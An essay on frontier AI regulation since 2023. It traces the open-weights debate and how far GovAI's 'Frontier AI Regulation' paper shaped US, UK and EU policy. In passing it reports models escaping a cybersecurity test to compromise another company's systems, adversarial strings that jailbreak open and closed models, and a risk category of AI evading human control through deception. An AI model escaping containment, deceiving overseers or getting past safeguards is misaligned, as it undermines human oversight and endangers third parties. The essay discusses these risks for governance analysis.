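Anderljung and two of the paper's other authors were firmer in a summary for GovAI's website. They praised open release only for non-frontier models and wanted developers to treat frontier models "more cautiously and with greater restraint". They said preventing the spread of frontier models was essential for safety but difficult.

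### Why nobody can recall a published model

Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards under which developers should be able to withdraw a model at short notice. They also advised against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless the developer had taken robust precautions.

A developer that publishes its weights can't meet this condition. It can delete the file from its own website but can't delete other people's copies, as Meta found with LLaMA. It can't reliably repair those copies either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that ordinary software updates usually benefit the user, while a safety update to a model often removes something some users want to keep. Safeguards can also be very easy to remove. Anyone could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one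 line of code.

Anderljung and colleagues were aware of this. To keep the ability to withdraw a model, they suggested, for example, not open-sourcing it until doing so appeared sufficiently safe. The condition would therefore delay open release rather than permanently ban it, and the four risk levels described earlier determine how long the delay lasts.

A developer could publish a model's weights only at the lowest of the paper's risk levels, where severe harm was extremely unlikely even after other people had improved the model. If tests found no severe risk but left significant uncertainty, the developer would have to keep the weights from high-risk parties, which is impossible once anyone can download them. If the model had both dangerous and safe uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities and restrict fine-tuning, and it can't do either without controlling the weights.

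A developer of open models would have to prove more before release than a closed rival. If both got the same inconclusive test results, the company selling online access could release its model immediately and monitor it. The open developer would have to wait, perhaps for the 12 months the paper suggested, and by then its model might be out of date.

In 2023 this would have affected almost nobody. Seger and colleagues cite Meta's July 2023 figure of 1,720,320 chip-hours for training the largest Llama 2 model. At the illustrative chip speed used earlier, that is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the paper's example threshold of 10^26 and below even 10^24, the lowest level at which the paper discusses minimal requirements for open releases. The rules would have begun to matter as open models approached the frontier, and open-source advocates wanted open models to reach it.

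### Howard's argument

Howard thought that closing the frontier in this way could destroy society. His essay began as the invited review described earlier. After the European Parliament added rules on foundation models to the AI Act, he broadened it into an attack on regulating model development in general. He discussed the issues with more than 70 experts.

Howard's argument depends on AI becoming enormously powerful. If progress stalled, he thought, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and cause some regulatory capture, which society could live with. If progress continued, he expected the rules to concentrate power. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as no manufacturer can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. The only way to ensure safety would therefore be to deny people direct access to models and give them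 restricted services such as ChatGPT. A few companies would then hold the full models and become far more powerful than everyone else. Anyone who wanted to compete would have to train a model, steal one or take control of an organisation that had one. Howard believed that differences in power on that scale had historically led to subservience and violence.

The claim about general-purpose models is true if "safe" means that nobody could ever do harm with one, but Anderljung and colleagues would have allowed a release if severe harm was very unlikely, or if safeguards reduced the risk with sufficiently high confidence. General-purpose tools also differ in how much harm they make possible. An amateur can use a pen to write a blackmail threat, but not to find out why an attempt to grow a virus has failed.

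The proposal would not necessarily have left the public with only restricted services, since harmless models could remain open. At the frontier, however, Howard identified a real incompatibility. If two companies trained identical models on identical data and one published its weights, the open model could never offer the same assurances as the closed one, because anyone could retrain it for a new purpose.

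Howard was also right that full access to a model is worth much more than access through a service. A company with the weights can study how the model works internally, retrain it without restrictions and use it to build a better one. Howard noted that in July 2023 the leading companies let customers fine-tune only older, less capable models. He expected the companies with full access to pull further ahead as AI became more useful for AI research.

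OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best weights private without being legally required to. A rule against open release concentrates power only if someone would otherwise have published a comparable model. The objection that such a rule would concentrate power is therefore more serious now than it was in 2023, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A rule that removed those open models would widen the gap considerably.

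Howard also argued that the controls would fail. A model is just a file of numbers, so people can steal it. Hundreds of companies, and most governments, could afford the $100 million or so that GPT-4 may have cost to train. Volunteers could also train models together on gaming computers, which together had more computing capacity than the machines then used for AI. Howard concluded that only global surveillance of computers and the bombing of data centres could ensure compliance with the paper's proposals.

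That conclusion is too strong, because a rule can reduce the number of dangerous releases without stopping all of them. Training a model across home computers is also harder than their combined capacity suggests, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data and home internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre. The argument also partly conflicts with the fear of concentrated power, since power isn't confined to a few firms if hundreds of companies and most governments can get a full model. Howard replies that it would still be confined to the rich and the unscrupulous. That would be a serious inequality, but a less extreme one than having a handful of companies stronger than any state.

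The last step, from inequality to violence, is the most speculative. Howard relied on a broad claim about history and a John F. Kennedy quotation on violent revolution, but he did not examine a case in which a technology licence had led to violence. Concentrated power would be dangerous even without violence, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that danger in their November 2023 text. They wanted governments to be able to stop companies from abusing market dominance, and to support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems. They also warned that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI. Their remedies would spread the benefits of the safer models, but only insiders would still have full access to the most powerful ones.

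Another disagreement was over which mistake would be harder to undo. Howard feared that a bad licensing system might become permanent because the companies that profited from it would defend it. He cited a comparison with leaded petrol, which remained on sale for decades although less harmful ways to prevent engine knocking existed. Seger and colleagues feared that publishing a model could not be undone. Publication is the harder of the two to reverse, because a legislature can repeal a law, however slowly, but nobody can recall a published model. A company that withholds a model can still publish it later. That is a good reason to wait if a model might help cause a catastrophe, but a poor reason to withhold every advanced model, because users lose something for as long as the delay lasts.

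### Regulating uses instead

Howard wanted the law to focus on what people do with AI. Someone who used a general-purpose tool to commit a crime would be liable, but its maker generally would not be, unless the maker had been negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Developers would disclose how they built and trained their models, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits first.

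Rules that place most duties on the people using a model would suit open models well, because those people know how they are using it. For example, a hospital that adapts an open model to read scans can test it on its own patients' scans, which the developer has never seen. Such rules would be much weaker against deliberate attacks, because terrorists would not comply with disclosure requirements.

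Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is true in a narrow sense, but the models that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity test and compromised another company's systems did so while a developer was testing them. A law on high-risk applications, such as medical devices, would probably not have covered them. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek made a broader case on Lawfare for overseeing development and release as well as use. They complained that constructing an apartment building attracted more public oversight than building a frontier model.

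Howard's most useful suggestion was to protect the things that an attacker would need or target, such as chemical laboratories and benchtop DNA printers. Such protection works against any model, including one published abroad. Howard reasoned that AI should be able to help find what needs protecting, because it can't exploit a weakness it can't identify. But fixing a weakness everywhere may take years, even if finding it takes only hours. He admitted that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, though he thought it smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

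Anthropic's Project Glasswing put part of this idea into practice by letting selected defenders use Mythos Preview. But these defenders had a head start only because Anthropic had not published the weights, so in this case protecting the targets depended on keeping the model closed.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers, a regulator would still have to decide whether those developers may publish their models' weights.

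### The webinar and GovAI's next paper

GovAI gave Howard a chance to raise his objections publicly with the paper's authors at its summer 2023 webinar, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* Anderljung and O'Keefe summarised the paper, then Howard and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, commented on it before a general discussion. Like Howard, Solaiman had given feedback on the paper.

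Solaiman's published research describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, which bears directly on Howard's choice between a full model and a restricted service. Downloadable models are near the open end. Their developers publish the weights but may withhold the training data or other parts. Seger and colleagues reproduced the gradient and used it to argue that developers had more than two options. A developer can, for example, let vetted researchers download the weights, or give them deeper access online than ordinary customers get.

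That study came out in September 2023, with Anderljung, Korinek and Schuett among its authors. It expanded on a point the July paper had covered in a few sentences. Seger and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but they expected this to change for some highly capable models and thought developers should not open-source those, at least initially.

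Seger and colleagues mainly argued that AI models differ from ordinary software. Howard had pointed out that much of the internet runs on open-source programs, and that letting many people inspect a system makes it safer. This is often true of software, because an attacker could probably find a flaw anyway, and a programmer can usually fix it completely and send out the fix in an automatic update. Seger and colleagues argued that a flaw in a large model is harder to understand, that fixes are often only partial, and that many users will never install them. They therefore thought that publishing a model would favour attackers more than publishing ordinary software does. They called this conclusion tentative, because it depends on the model and on what its developer publishes.

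One example from Seger and colleagues supports both sides. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. Similar strings worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Seger and colleagues saw this as evidence that publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others, but the companies also learned about a weakness they needed to fix. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave Congress a clearer example of the benefits of open models. Researchers at the University of Maryland had used OPT, an open model from Meta, in their work on watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated text.

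Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of these benefits without publishing the weights. They could release larger versions of a model in stages, pay outsiders to find safety problems, and give researchers special access. But the developer would decide who gets access and what they can study. To reduce that power, Seger and colleagues suggested that a body representing several groups could control researchers' access. This would answer part of Howard's objection, but only if the body could overrule the developer.

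Seger and colleagues also questioned whether open release would spread power as widely as its supporters hoped. More people could modify a model, but few could afford to train a new one. The largest Llama 2 model cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. The original developer could also build other people's improvements into its own products. Seger and colleagues added that people can benefit from a model without having it. If one laboratory uses a closed model to discover a drug, everyone who needs the drug can benefit. That is a fair point, but it requires trust in whoever controls the model, and Howard's essay was largely about why the public should not have to give that trust.

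Opposition to restrictions continued that autumn. Adam Thierer, who spoke at a Brookings webinar with Hadfield and Korinek on 14 September, wrote for Technology Liberation Front (2023) that AI policy might turn into an "all-out war on computation" and on open-source innovation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a joint statement in favour of openness, joining others in arguing that public weights could support research, competition and transparency.

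### Marginal risk

By early 2024 the two sides had many examples but no agreed way to weigh them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, the misuse that open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology. Several of the co-authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Hugging Face, Meta, GitHub and Mozilla's AI company. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that an earlier policy brief had recommended the same approach.

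How much an open model adds to misuse can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 10 in 100 would-be hackers succeed with existing tools, 12 with a closed model that blocks most misuse, and 20 with an open model. The open model adds 10 successes compared with existing tools, but 8 compared with the closed model. If the closed model's safeguards were useless, it might help as many hackers as the open model, which would then add no successes by that comparison.

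Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or governments look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 images |
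| Assess existing defences | Organisations use layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Social media platforms can remove known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The researchers knew of no successful attack of this kind using open models | Open models made it easier for non-experts to target particular people, and several incidents had already caused harm |
| Consider new defences | Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible |
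| State the assumptions | Defenders will still have better access to the best tools, and better models won't greatly change the balance | People will continue to misuse existing models even if new ones have better safeguards |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images. Open models can't be recalled in either case, so the inability to withdraw a model doesn't establish how much harm it adds.

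Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that this didn't make those studies wrong. On biological weapons, they cited two recent studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. They also thought getting information might not be an attacker's main obstacle.

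The July 2023 paper had used a similar test, counting a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly raised the risk. The deeper disagreement was about what to do without good evidence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to keep a model's weights from dangerous actors while significant uncertainty remained. Kapoor and colleagues wanted more research first, and would consider further restrictions only if it showed enough marginal risk. On 21 February 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency also sought evidence, asking the public about the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, according to CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024).

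Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework has limits. It provides no way to weigh an open model's benefits against its risks, and so no way to decide whether to release one. It also doesn't cover unforeseen dangers, which were a large part of the case for regulating frontier models.

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement on cybersecurity needs revisiting because it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, and Mythos Preview has made that assumption much less secure. They could also reasonably say in 2024 that the safeguards on closed models were fallible, so an open model might add little risk. But by July 2026 the best closed models resisted every attack in FAR.AI's tests. Someone who can't get past those safeguards has more to gain from an open model, even if it is several months behind.

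### Open models near the frontier

By 2025 OpenAI and Meta appeared to be settling on a compromise in which they would publish older capabilities and sell access to the newest, though no law required it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes how OpenAI published GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years, two days before it released the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model. Meta, long the leading American advocate of open models, delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future systems closed.

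The essay opposed this compromise. It argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only with strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. Otherwise, it said, businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which AI Frontiers called "digital feudalism". Developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These numbers show how much people value being able to adapt a model, but not how many of the versions are used.

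The AI Frontiers essay made a more careful case than Howard had. It accepted that restricting access to the weights measurably lowered some risks at OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposed requiring frontier developers, if necessary, to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why they chose to publish. These duties are close to the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. The main difference is that the government could not normally refuse permission for a release.

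The essay stated in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages, but this assessment went out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, partly because it was good at developing exploits. A rule that applies only once there is confident evidence has to work quickly when open models can match a new ability within months.

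A developer could try to make an open model less dangerous by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. A user could not undo this by deleting a line of code, as they could with a filter. But someone with the weights could train the model on similar material.

The omission might also achieve little to begin with. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, but the model became skilled at it through general improvements in coding and reasoning. This supports Howard's claim that developers can't make a general-purpose model safe in itself, but it is also a reason to be cautious about publishing the weights.

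Under the standards proposed in 2023, the developer of an open frontier model would have to resolve any significant uncertainty about severe risk before releasing it for download. This requirement would have made little practical difference in 2023, but by December 2026 it could have delayed a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka estimated to be about three months behind the best closed models.

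## How far did the paper shape government policy in 2023?

No government made the paper's safety standards compulsory in 2023. Two US senators proposed AI licences in September, on 30 October President Biden ordered companies to report on very large AI models, and 28 governments signed a declaration about the dangers of "frontier" AI at the start of November. All three resemble parts of "Frontier AI Regulation", but the resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because many people were making similar proposals that summer.

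The strongest evidence of influence would be a citation or a drafter's recollection of using the paper. Shared wording also counts for a lot if it is so unusual that two people would hardly arrive at it separately. Evidence that an author advised officials counts for less, because they can ignore the advice. Dates can only rule influence out, and any match loses most of its value if an earlier text explains it equally well. Influence is therefore documented if there is a citation or a drafter's confirmation, and probable if distinctive wording matches and there is no better explanation. It is possible if the ideas match and the dates fit, but the case for it is weak if something else explains the match better.

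### Advice to the White House

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on national priorities for AI. In GovAI's submission, dated the day after the paper came out, Schuett and colleagues cited the paper for their definition of frontier models and repeated its four safety standards in nearly the same words. They added a fifth, that developers should comply with cybersecurity standards. They also suggested starting with a voluntary pilot, in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would report their compute use and capability test results to the government.

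The submission presented the paper's argument to White House staff nearly four months before Biden's order. It shows that the advice was given, but not that anyone acted on it. Its most relevant recommendation was that developers report training runs above a threshold, but it gave no number for that threshold.

Others gave the office similar advice. On 20 July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) recommended tracking the data centres that could efficiently produce frontier models, setting minimum cybersecurity standards for those centres, and checking customers who used large amounts of compute. Two of the paper's authors, Anderljung and Fist, were affiliated with CNAS, so its advice was not fully independent of the paper. But the White House's question had already mentioned registration, certification and licensing as possible models for oversight, so officials did not need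 the paper to learn of these options.

### The order's list of dangers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), doesn't cite "Frontier AI Regulation", but executive orders rarely cite research, so this means little. The order also calls the models it covers "dual-use foundation models" rather than using the paper's term, "frontier AI models".

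The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks, and each has a counterpart in the paper's list of dangerous capabilities.

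| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, 6 July | Executive Order 14110, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons | Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Disinformation | Producing and spreading highly persuasive material tailored to each person | No counterpart |
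| Cyberattack | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities", with a footnote on automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | "powerful offensive cyber operations" through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

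The list was already in the paper's 6 July version, so its authors can't have taken it from the order when they revised the paper in November.

The last row is the strongest evidence that the paper influenced the order. The order repeats seven of the nine words in the paper's item, in the same sequence, and has "evasion" where the paper has "evading". The topic alone could have come from elsewhere, since many people feared that an AI system might deceive its operators, and Shevlane and colleagues had included deception among their nine areas to test. But a drafter who was only summarising common worries would be unlikely to write something so close to the paper's odd, slightly clumsy "through means of deception and obfuscation".

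The rest of the list gives some support. The order presents its three examples in the same sequence as the paper, but leaves out disinformation. The cyber example also closely matches the paper's footnote, though this is weaker evidence because security specialists often talk about vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

Other parts of the definition came from elsewhere. The words about broad data and self-supervision go back to the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", which Anderljung and colleagues had quoted for the same purpose. The list of things at risk repeats the definition of critical infrastructure in American law, which the order cites a few lines earlier. The weapons example seems to combine the paper's wording with that of a promise companies made to the White House in July, to test whether their systems lowered barriers to developing, designing, acquiring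 or using weapons. The order's "acquire, or use" resembles the promise, while "non-experts" and "synthesize" resemble the paper.

The paper therefore probably influenced this list. Both sets of drafters might have taken the phrase about deception from an earlier text, but the simpler explanation is that the list's drafters borrowed it, directly or indirectly, from a widely discussed paper.

The list had little immediate legal effect, however. The order told the Commerce Department to decide which models companies had to report. Until the department did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, whether or not it was capable of deception.

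### Where 10^26 came from

The order set that amount at 10^26 operations, the same number that Anderljung and colleagues had given as an example in their appendix. That number too was in the version of 6 July, but it need not have come from the paper. On 22 June, two weeks before the paper came out, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, urged a House committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

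The number appeared in several forms during 2023.

| Source | Training run | Group of chips | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, undated | 10^27 bit operations, or about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers | 1,000 chips | A licence |
| Matheny, 22 June | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | A report to the government |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 6 July | 10^26 FLOP, as an example | No figure in the appendix | Treatment as potentially dangerous, or an exemption for models below the line |
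| Alstott, 19 September | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips | Security rules and an independent assessment |
| Executive Order 14110, 30 October | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | 10^20 operations a second | A report to the government |

Matheny's proposal is closer to the order than the appendix is, because it attached the number to a reporting duty and applied a similar duty to groups of chips. But the White House didn't copy all of RAND's figures. If a leading chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, the order's limit for a cluster is roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure and 100 times Matheny's. The order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences also has no counterpart in either RAND testimony or the paper's appendix.

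The unsigned licensing memo suggests that RAND had been working with a threshold of about this size for some time. The memo and Matheny's testimony both use 1,000 chips and 100 billion parameters. A sentence in the memo about AI hastening the spread of "bioweapons, cyberweapons, nuclear weapons" and threats not yet conceived reappears almost word for word in Alstott's testimony. The memo refers to an April 2023 government consultation as recent, so it was probably written that spring. This evidence doesn't prove that the memo came from RAND, but it makes that a reasonable guess.

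Matheny might still have heard the number from someone working on the paper. "Frontier AI Regulation" was discussed in draft at a workshop and cites Matheny's support for licensing, so the people involved were following each other's work. Or nobody may have needed to borrow the number, since anyone who wanted a round limit safely above the largest existing model would probably have chosen 10^26. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system made before.

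Two later accounts of the metric do not name an inventor. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls it the best measure available "by general consensus". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face says it emerged in good faith ahead of Biden's order.

The best argument that the paper influenced the threshold is based on how the order uses the threshold, rather than on the number itself. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by their dangers, then suggested using compute to identify models that might be dangerous. The order similarly defines dual-use models by their dangers and uses compute to decide which "potential" dual-use models companies must report. Matheny and Alstott had used size without first defining models by their dangers. But a competent government lawyer could have come up with the order's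 approach independently, so the paper's influence on the threshold is only a possibility.

### RAND and the drafting

There is much better evidence that RAND influenced the order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding details. According to the letter, a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations on some provisions. Cruz also cited a Politico report that Alstott's team had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duties and the 10^26 threshold.

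The letter is a hostile source, since Cruz was trying to show that the order was part of a campaign to censor Americans, and most of the account of the drafting comes from Politico. But RAND disputed only the extent of its role, so its influence counts as documented.

Cruz exaggerated how much of RAND's advice the order adopted. In his letter, he said that it captured all six of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September. The order did include some of them, such as reports on large clusters and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But Alstott had wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, so that unsafe ones could be held back, and the order only asked companies to report their own test results. He had also wanted cluster owners to identify anyone running a very large computation, while the order's rules for cloud companies applied to foreign customers.

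The order's legal basis also suggests the influence of RAND, or at least of the memo. Anderljung and colleagues had left it to policy and legal professionals to decide which powers a regulator would use. The memo proposed using one section of the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law mentioned earlier, to make companies report on their hardware and perhaps their training runs. It called this a "novel, though credible" use of the law. About six months later, the order used the same act to require both kinds of report.

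RAND's role doesn't rule out the paper's influence, since RAND staff may have brought the paper's wording into the order. In June, RAND's Matheny recommended rules for "large" AI models, and by September his colleague Alstott was recommending them for "frontier models". This is only weak evidence that RAND took the word "frontier" from the paper, because many people were using it by then.

The two groups also shared a funder. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied most of GovAI's money, gave RAND $16 million in 2023, according to Cruz's letter. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. It was a separate grant-making foundation. But the shared funding does show how small the field was. When the same few dozen people read each other's drafts, attend the same workshops and take turns working in government, it is hard to say whose idea reached the president.

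### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing large models or intended to. Each company would have to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It would also have to report who owned and held the model weights, how the company protected them, how its models performed in red-team tests, and what it had done to make them safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests.

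The White House's reporting requirement corresponds to two of the paper's three building blocks, safety standards and regulatory visibility, which Anderljung and colleagues had asked governments to start with. But Microsoft had already asked in May that developers give notice of large training runs, and Matheny had asked for reports in June. The White House would probably have required some kind of report even without the paper.

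"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that developers test their models thoroughly, with outside help, which would have avoided a weakness in the order's reporting duty. Until NIST had finished its guidelines, the order required a company to report the results of any relevant red-team testing it had conducted, so a company that had done little testing would have little to report.

Anderljung and Korinek were more hopeful about this in a Lawfare article in January 2024. They thought companies would want to be able to say yes when the government asked whether they were following NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and might behave better as a result. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect. Anderljung and Korinek called the order an important first step and saw a growing global consensus that the most advanced systems needed special attention. They cited the promises companies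 made to the White House in July, the declaration 28 governments signed in November, and the EU's provisional agreement on its AI Act in December.

### The July commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July, fifteen days after the paper came out, the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, had promised to test their models internally and with outside experts before release. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The testing promises applied to models more powerful than any then available.

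The published paper had little influence on the commitments that the White House agreed with seven companies. The commitments overlap with the paper's standards on risk assessment and outside scrutiny, but they came only fifteen days later, too soon for the paper to have prompted them. The White House had to agree a text with all seven companies and had been talking to their leaders since the spring. The overlap is better explained by company staff working on both. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, and those companies already had reasons to favour this kind of testing.

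The companies' July commitments had a clearer effect on the executive order. Under the order, companies were to report test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication until NIST issued its guidelines. The commitments had covered the same subjects in the same sequence, while the paper's list of examples includes neither self-replication nor the use of tools. The drafters therefore seem to have taken some of their definition from the paper and much of their list of tests from the commitments.

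On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. The forum is an industry body, so its creation was not government policy, but it helped settle the vocabulary that governments used that autumn. Three of the four companies had staff among the paper's authors, and the forum may have taken its name from the paper, but it didn't take its definition from there. As described earlier, the forum compared each model with the most advanced existing ones and didn't mention danger. Some of the paper's authors had preferred a definition of that kind, but Shevlane and colleagues had already published one in May.

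### The senators' licence

The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September came closer than any other 2023 document to the paper's strongest option. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed most of the framework's elements two months earlier.

Sam Altman's testimony is enough to explain Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal without the paper's influence. On 16 May, he proposed a licensing agency to the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican.

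The senators would also have required licences for models such as GPT-4, while Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might be too burdensome. The senators also wanted to license models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which fell outside the paper's focus on severe risks from general-purpose models. The paper may have reassured the senators' staff that serious people supported licensing, but it had little influence on the framework.

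### Britain's definition

Britain adopted the word "frontier" much more eagerly than the White House did. In September the government changed the name of its team studying the safety of advanced models from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce. It then held an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, 28 governments, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

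The declaration applies the term "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that can handle "a wide variety of tasks" and are at least as capable as the leading models of the day. A model therefore qualifies by being advanced, whether or not it might be dangerous, which is the reverse of the paper's approach.

The declaration's comparison with other models is closer to the definition in Shevlane and colleagues' study, which Anderljung and colleagues quoted in a footnote. But that definition also requires a frontier model to differ from existing ones in scale, design or its mix of abilities, and the declaration has no such condition. The Frontier Model Forum's definition is a better match than either, because it also refers to "a wide variety of tasks" and to the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The British government seems to have taken its definition from the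 companies, or from a source that both used.

The declaration also covers some narrow AI systems that could cause similar harm. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left such systems to other laws, so a drafter working from the paper would have had to depart from it on this point.

In October, shortly before the summit, Britain published a guide to emerging safety practices for frontier AI companies. It covered capability tests, red teaming, the security of model weights and ways to respond to misuse. These practices resemble the paper's standards, but they also resemble the July commitments and the safety policy Anthropic published in September. Anderljung had worked on AI regulation in the Cabinet Office the year before, so British officials probably knew about the paper. It may have influenced their choice of the word "frontier", but they could have found the word in several other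 places.

### What governments left out

Of these documents, only the senators' framework proposed licensing, and it never became law. The July commitments were voluntary, and the Bletchley Declaration created no duties for companies. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said a few days before the summit that the country would not rush to regulate. Biden's order required companies to tell the government what they were doing, but they did not need its permission to proceed.

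The executive order began with standards and reports and left licensing for later, which was the sequence the paper had proposed. The absence of licensing therefore doesn't mean that the order rejected the paper. "Frontier AI Regulation" had not recommended that any government introduce licensing in 2023, and the GovAI submission was just as hesitant. A president also couldn't have created a full licensing system without Congress.

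The order's other omissions matter more, because the paper proposed these measures for any frontier model. The order did not require outside experts to examine a model before its release. It did not require a company to withhold a model or restrict access to it after a bad test result. It also gave no authority the power to punish a company for releasing a dangerous model.

Anderljung and Korinek thought it unclear whether the government could do anything if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a significantly dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The president had emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair business practices, and the Energy Department could restrict information about weapons of mass destruction, but Congress had not designed any of these powers for AI models.

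They wanted a new federal regulator, perhaps within the Commerce Department, that could turn standards into binding rules. For the riskiest systems, a company would have to convince this regulator that its model posed no unacceptable risk. They thought the company should bear the burden of proof because companies knew far more about their models than officials did. This proposal went further than the July paper, which had treated licensing as something that might become necessary. It also depended on Congress, since the next president could abolish a regulator created by executive order, just as Donald Trump ended the reporting duties when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

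## Which of its proposals have become law since 2024?

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws on frontier models, while Congress had passed none. These laws mostly deal with the paper's first two building blocks, safety standards and regulatory visibility. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will test their models and what they will do about the results. Regulators can fine developers who break the rules, but none of these laws requires developers to get a licence.

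Many provisions of these laws resemble proposals in the 2023 paper. The resemblance doesn't show that legislators drew on the paper, because by 2024 companies, standards bodies and other researchers were promoting most of the same measures.

| Proposal in the 2023 paper | European Union | California and New York | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Adopted for models above 10^25 FLOP | Weakened: large developers write their own framework and must follow it | Omitted, though companies can volunteer for government tests |
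| Let outsiders examine the model | Weakened: expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Weakened: developers disclose how far they use outsiders | Omitted, though six companies have agreed to hire auditors |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | Adopted in part: the European Commission can order a withdrawal | Omitted as a general rule | Omitted, though officials have used an export law |
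| Register with a regulator | Adopted: developers notify the Commission | Omitted in California | Omitted |
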